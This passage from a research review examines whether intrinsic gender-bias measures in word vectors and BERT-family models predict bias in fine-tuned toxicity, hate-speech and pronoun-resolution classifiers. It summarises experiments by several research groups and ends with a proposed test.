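| Joy | 92 | 291 | 197 | 177 |
| Fear | 177 | 204 | 175 | 199 |
| Sadness | 339 | 44 | 243 | 128 |
| Anger | 18 | 366 | 161 | 212 |

The original networks nearly always rated men as angrier and women as sadder. Removing the gender directions made the results much more even, although the sadness network still scored the female version higher almost twice as often as the male version. Average score differences also mostly shrank, by about 64% for joy, and the networks predicted emotion about as accurately as before.

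This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the vectors and the decisions changed with them. It would be stronger if they had also removed a random direction from each layer, to check that the effect was specific to the gender directions. The experiment also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, in which BERT's weights can adapt and may restore what was removed.

Another of their results counts against using a single score. The joy network gave the male version a higher score in 291 pairs when they trained it on BERT's final layer, but gave the female version a higher score in 310 when they trained it on the layer just below. The same BERT model therefore produced opposite biases, and direct bias could not have predicted which one would appear because it ignores direction.

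In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2022) trained 63 classifiers to judge film reviews, using seven public BERT models and nine training conditions. They compared the ratings of female and male versions of the same text, and almost all of the classifiers had a significant gender bias. They concluded that the bias came from the public models rather than from the reviews. This supports bias transfer for sentiment, but a developer would still need to know whether an intrinsic score can identify the models that cause the most bias.

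Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether reducing bias in a model can also reduce it in classifiers later fine-tuned from that model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, discarded the classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on another dataset without further bias reduction. To reduce bias in hate speech detection, they penalised the model whenever deleting a word such as "Muslim" changed its prediction a lot.

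The datasets contain posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives the total false positive gap on template sentences, summed over the identity terms. In the middle two rows, the model was first trained on the dataset not named at the top of the column.

| Training (Jin and colleagues, RoBERTa) | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| This dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
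| Other dataset first, no bias reduction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with bias reduction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| This dataset only, with bias reduction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Bias reduction in the first stage seems to carry over to the second, but about three-quarters of the improvement came just from training on a second dataset, and the rest was smaller than the variation between runs. The effect was clearer when the two stages used different halves of the Gab data. In that case, adding bias reduction to the first stage lowered the total from 17.7 to 10.0.

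The researchers' gender experiment tested pronoun resolution, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. A biased model does better on sentences like this one, which fit occupational stereotypes, than on the same sentences with the pronouns swapped. RoBERTa had a gap of 8.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers first trained it to predict occupations from biographies, the gap grew to 10.5, and reducing bias during that first stage lowered it only to 9.3.

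So the precaution did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the increase from 8.0 to 10.5 suggests that one round of fine-tuning can leave a gender bias that persists through the next. Reusing a model fine-tuned on RtGender could carry a similar risk. Jin and colleagues judged the models by their decisions, so the results don't show whether measuring direct bias would have given any warning.

### Tests with fixed word vectors

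The best-known evidence against intrinsic scores comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who used fixed word vectors rather than BERT. Their intrinsic measure was WEAT, the word association test. For a word w, it first calculates

s(w) = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words

The score is the average s of one group of words, such as career words, minus the average s of another, such as family words, with this difference divided by the standard deviation of s across both groups. A positive score here means career words are more male on average than family words.

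Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors and made many versions with more or less gender bias. They did this either by deleting sentences that fitted or contradicted stereotypes before training or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart afterwards. They then froze each set of vectors, trained a classifier on it, and compared the WEAT score with the gap in the classifier's performance.

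For hate speech in English, they found no overall relationship between WEAT score and either precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) or recall (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier catches). A higher WEAT score went with a larger recall gap when they had moved the word vectors but a smaller one when they had deleted sentences, and the two trends cancelled out.

Even with unaltered vectors, the direction of the gender gap in precision depended on which standard set was used. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech targeting men than for hate speech targeting women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech targeting men with both sets.

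In pronoun resolution, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the system's gender bias for word2vec but none for fastText. Spanish hate speech detection showed no positive correlation for gender. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in reducing bias. They expected larger models to behave even less predictably but did not test any.

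In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had been measuring different biases. For example, one of the standard WEAT lists compares mathematics words with arts words, while the pronoun test concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with word lists matched to each task. For pronoun resolution, they used the occupations in the test. For hate speech, they looked for words unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets about one gender, then chose from these by hand.

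| Performance gap (Katô and Miyao) | Correlation with WEAT, standard lists | Correlation with WEAT, matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, all measures | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.25 to −0.03 | −0.14 to −0.11 |
| Hate speech, recall | −0.15 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.33 |

For pronoun resolution, the correlation rose from negligible to very strong with the matched lists, so the original negative result for that task was largely due to the choice of words. Matching made little difference for hate speech, where the strongest correlation, 0.33, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the rankings.

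There may still be a weak effect on hate speech detection. If the vectors link male words with hateful words, the classifier should flag more tweets about men, which would raise recall and lower precision for men. The correlations with matched lists all have the expected signs, but only one (0.33) is statistically significant, and with several tests, one significant result could easily occur by chance.

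The strong relationship found for pronouns might be weaker among vectors that had not been deliberately altered. Katô and Miyao expanded the matched lists and used them both to alter the vectors and to score them, so the vectors differed mainly in the associations that WEAT measures. Some bias also remained when the WEAT score was zero, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

### Tests with BERT and RoBERTa

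Steed and colleagues provide the most relevant test of bias transfer, because one of their tasks was toxicity classification. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had studied. To measure bias before fine-tuning, they asked RoBERTa to fill the gap in sentences like "Muslim people are ___" and had a sentiment classifier rate how negative its top 20 suggestions were. They then compared those ratings with the finished classifier's errors on comments that mentioned each of 50 identity terms. (Their formula describes missed toxic comments, although they call the errors false positives throughout.)

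Terms with worse associations before fine-tuning also tended to have higher error rates afterwards, with a correlation of 0.59. But this could happen without any transfer if a term such as "gay" appears in hostile contexts in both the pre-training text and the Wikipedia comments. So the researchers changed the pre-trained model, for instance by adding random noise to its word vectors or skipping pre-training altogether. These changes greatly altered the associations before fine-tuning but had much less effect on the classifier's pattern of errors. Even without pre-training, the model's error pattern had a correlation of 0.64 with the normal model's.

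A regression across all the pre-trained versions gave a similar result. A 0.1 increase in a term's negative associations, about one standard deviation, raised the false positive rate by 3.7%. When the share of toxic comments among those containing the term rose by ten percentage points, the false positive rate rose by 6.3%. Steed and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning data explain most of the bias.

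Their tables support that conclusion better for occupations than for toxicity. For unmodified RoBERTa, the two effects on toxicity were nearly equal, at about 5.9% and 6.5%. Controlling for the fine-tuning data also left the effect of the earlier associations almost unchanged, so the data don't account for that effect. The fine-tuning data do explain more of the variation between terms. In this analysis, the associations alone explained 7% of it, and adding the data raised that to 29%.

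Pre-training mattered most when the fine-tuning data contained no examples of the identity terms. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term and trained the classifier again. RoBERTa's pattern of errors hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.93), whereas the correlation for a model without pre-training was only 0.09. RoBERTa even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Developers therefore can't prevent this kind of bias just by removing sensitive words from the fine-tuning data.

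The gender test most like a test of direct bias used the biographies. Steed and colleagues estimated a gender subspace, which is like a gender direction but can have several dimensions, and changed each word vector h to

h′ = h − γ × (the part of h in the gender subspace)

Setting γ to 1 removes the gender component, and negative values strengthen it. Values from −50 to 50 were tested before fine-tuning. The changes affected how strongly RoBERTa linked occupations with "she" or "he" but barely affected the fine-tuned classifier. Even at γ = 50, the pattern of gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female ones.

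*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of this work with the smaller version of BERT and 25 identity terms, and reached the same main conclusion. Balancing the number of women's and men's biographies did not help, but removing 75 words whose BERT vectors were close to "he" or "she", in addition to the pronouns, reduced the gender gap for every occupation.

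Gendered vectors seem more useful for locating gender information in a dataset than for showing how much a classifier will use it. Baksi and colleagues used them to find the words in the training data that reveal gender, then checked how removing those words affected the classifier's decisions. They also added up how far the words in each biography pointed along word2vec's gender direction, and could tell women's biographies from men's with 96% accuracy.

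Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, come closest to testing gender bias in the classifiers this report covers. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the 2019 Jigsaw data, keeping about 400,000 comments that crowd workers had labelled for identity. They removed a gender subspace from some models before fine-tuning. For others, they swapped the identities in the training comments so that women and men appeared in the same contexts. The table shows the size of the true positive gap between women and men, in percentage points.

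| Training (Elsafoury and colleagues) | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Gender subspace removed first | 4.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Identities swapped in the training data | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Removing gender from the vectors narrowed the gap in two models but widened it in BERT, while changing the training data narrowed it in all three. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers used the same swapping method to change the training data and to build the test comments. Still, changing the training data clearly gave them more control over the result than changing the vectors did.

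The false positive gap was under one point for RoBERTa and ALBERT. For BERT, one table gives 0.8 points and another gives 9, apparently for the same classifier and test. The larger figure is probably a misprint. After the researchers removed the gender subspace, BERT's gap was 1.1 points, which they count as an improvement, but it would be a slight deterioration if the original figure was 0.8.

They also tried removing the subspace after fine-tuning. BERT's gender gaps almost disappeared, but its AUC fell to 0.478, slightly worse than guessing, so the small gaps mean little.

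Elsafoury and colleagues report that intrinsic bias correlates with unfair decisions, contrary to earlier studies, but only one of their three intrinsic measures supports this. Gaps were larger in models with higher scores on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences. They were smaller in models with higher scores on SEAT, which applies WEAT to whole sentences. StereoSet, another test of stereotypical preferences, had no consistent relationship with the gaps.

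The study is also too small to settle the question. Each correlation between the training data and a model's gaps has only three data points, for gender, race and religion, and the correlations for the intrinsic measures seem to have equally few. With only three points, two unrelated variables will show a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 about half the time. The results of changing the training data are more convincing than any of these correlations.

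### Why the studies disagree

An intrinsic score is most useful when it measures nearly what the task requires. To resolve a pronoun, a program has to decide whether "he" goes with "physician" or "secretary", and WEAT with matched lists measures how close those words are. Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech detection is different because a hateful word doesn't make a tweet hateful. Someone may be quoting an insult or objecting to it, and a single word's vector doesn't capture that context.

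Direct bias has another disadvantage for toxicity: it scores profession words, and whether a comment is abusive rarely depends on whether it mentions a nurse or an engineer. Even if fine-tuning moved "nurse" so close to the female words that BERT treated it like "she", the classifier would probably be affected no more than by swapping all the gendered words in a comment. Chen, Ji and Evans found that this swap made a difference of less than one percentage point for harmless comments.

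A gap that small is also hard to predict. If ten classifiers all have gaps between 0.5 and 1 point, much of the difference between them will come from the choice of test comments and from chance in training. Even a good intrinsic measure would then correlate only weakly with the gaps. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a much clearer bias to study in emotion prediction, where their original networks favoured the same gender in up to 95% of pairs.

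The choice of test data can also affect whether word vectors appear to predict classifier behaviour. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found that measurements of gender bias varied significantly with the dataset, its composition and the metric. In the study by Elsafoury and colleagues, the BERT classifier had a true positive gap of 11.1 points on the original Jigsaw test comments and 3.6 on the balanced ones. BERT had the largest gap of the three models on the original comments, but ALBERT had the largest on the balanced comments. A model's intrinsic score doesn't depend on the test comments, so ranking the models by that score can't match both results.

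The studies also examine the vectors at different times. Steed and colleagues and Baksi and colleagues altered the model before fine-tuning, which could then have undone their changes. The 2020 experiment measured direct bias after fine-tuning, on the vectors the classifier used. A score taken then could in principle predict the classifier's behaviour better, and the failure of interventions made before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out.

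### Association and decisions in newer models

More recent evidence also suggests that a model can encode a strong association that does not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, from August 2026, tested eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It examined social class rather than gender, using Chilean surnames that are either typical of the elite or common in the general population.

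To measure association, the study gave each model only a surname and asked it to divide 100 probability points among possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. To measure decisions, it gave the models 192 invented profiles of applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile appeared with different surnames but the same qualifications.

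Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones, yet its decisions differed between the two groups by only 0.01 score points on average. Llama 4 Maverick had a much weaker association, at 7 points, but was the only model with a statistically significant difference in its decisions, and that difference was small. For five of the eight models, the results rule out an effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

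Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The individual cases are more informative, especially Gemini, which had a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions. The study measured associations through the models' answers rather than their vectors, and its profiles contained clear evidence about each applicant. A model might rely more on a surname, or on gender, when it has less evidence.

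### What the training data explain and what the score explains

Whether the fine-tuning data affect a classifier's bias is a separate question from whether direct bias measures the size of that effect.

Several kinds of experiment support the claim about the data. Classifiers trained on tweets labelled for sexism had far wider gender gaps than those trained on general abuse. Swapping gendered words in the training data narrowed the gaps in several kinds of model, including BERT. In regressions by Steed and colleagues and by Baksi and colleagues, the data also mattered more than the pre-trained model, although for toxicity the pre-trained model still had a substantial effect.

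The claim about direct bias lacks that support. The 2020 experiment did not compare its scores with a classifier's decisions, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, Katô and Miyao, and Elsafoury and colleagues all used other intrinsic measures, so their results don't prove that direct bias fails. But WEAT, like direct bias, relies on cosines between words, and it performed badly for hate speech even with carefully matched word lists.

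Some other intrinsic measures look more promising, such as the cosine measure that did well in Hosseinpour's comparison of toxicity classifiers. Katô and Miyao mention compression, which detects bias by training a classifier on a model's vectors and has correlated fairly well with decisions. These results may not hold for direct bias.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly little compute by fine-tuning BERT on many versions of the Jigsaw data, making the toxicity labels depend on gender a little more in each. For every classifier, they could calculate direct bias and count how often swapping the gendered words in a comment changes the decision. If both rose together, direct bias would be useful for toxicity classifiers after all. If only the number of changed decisions rose, developers would have good reason to ignore direct bias.
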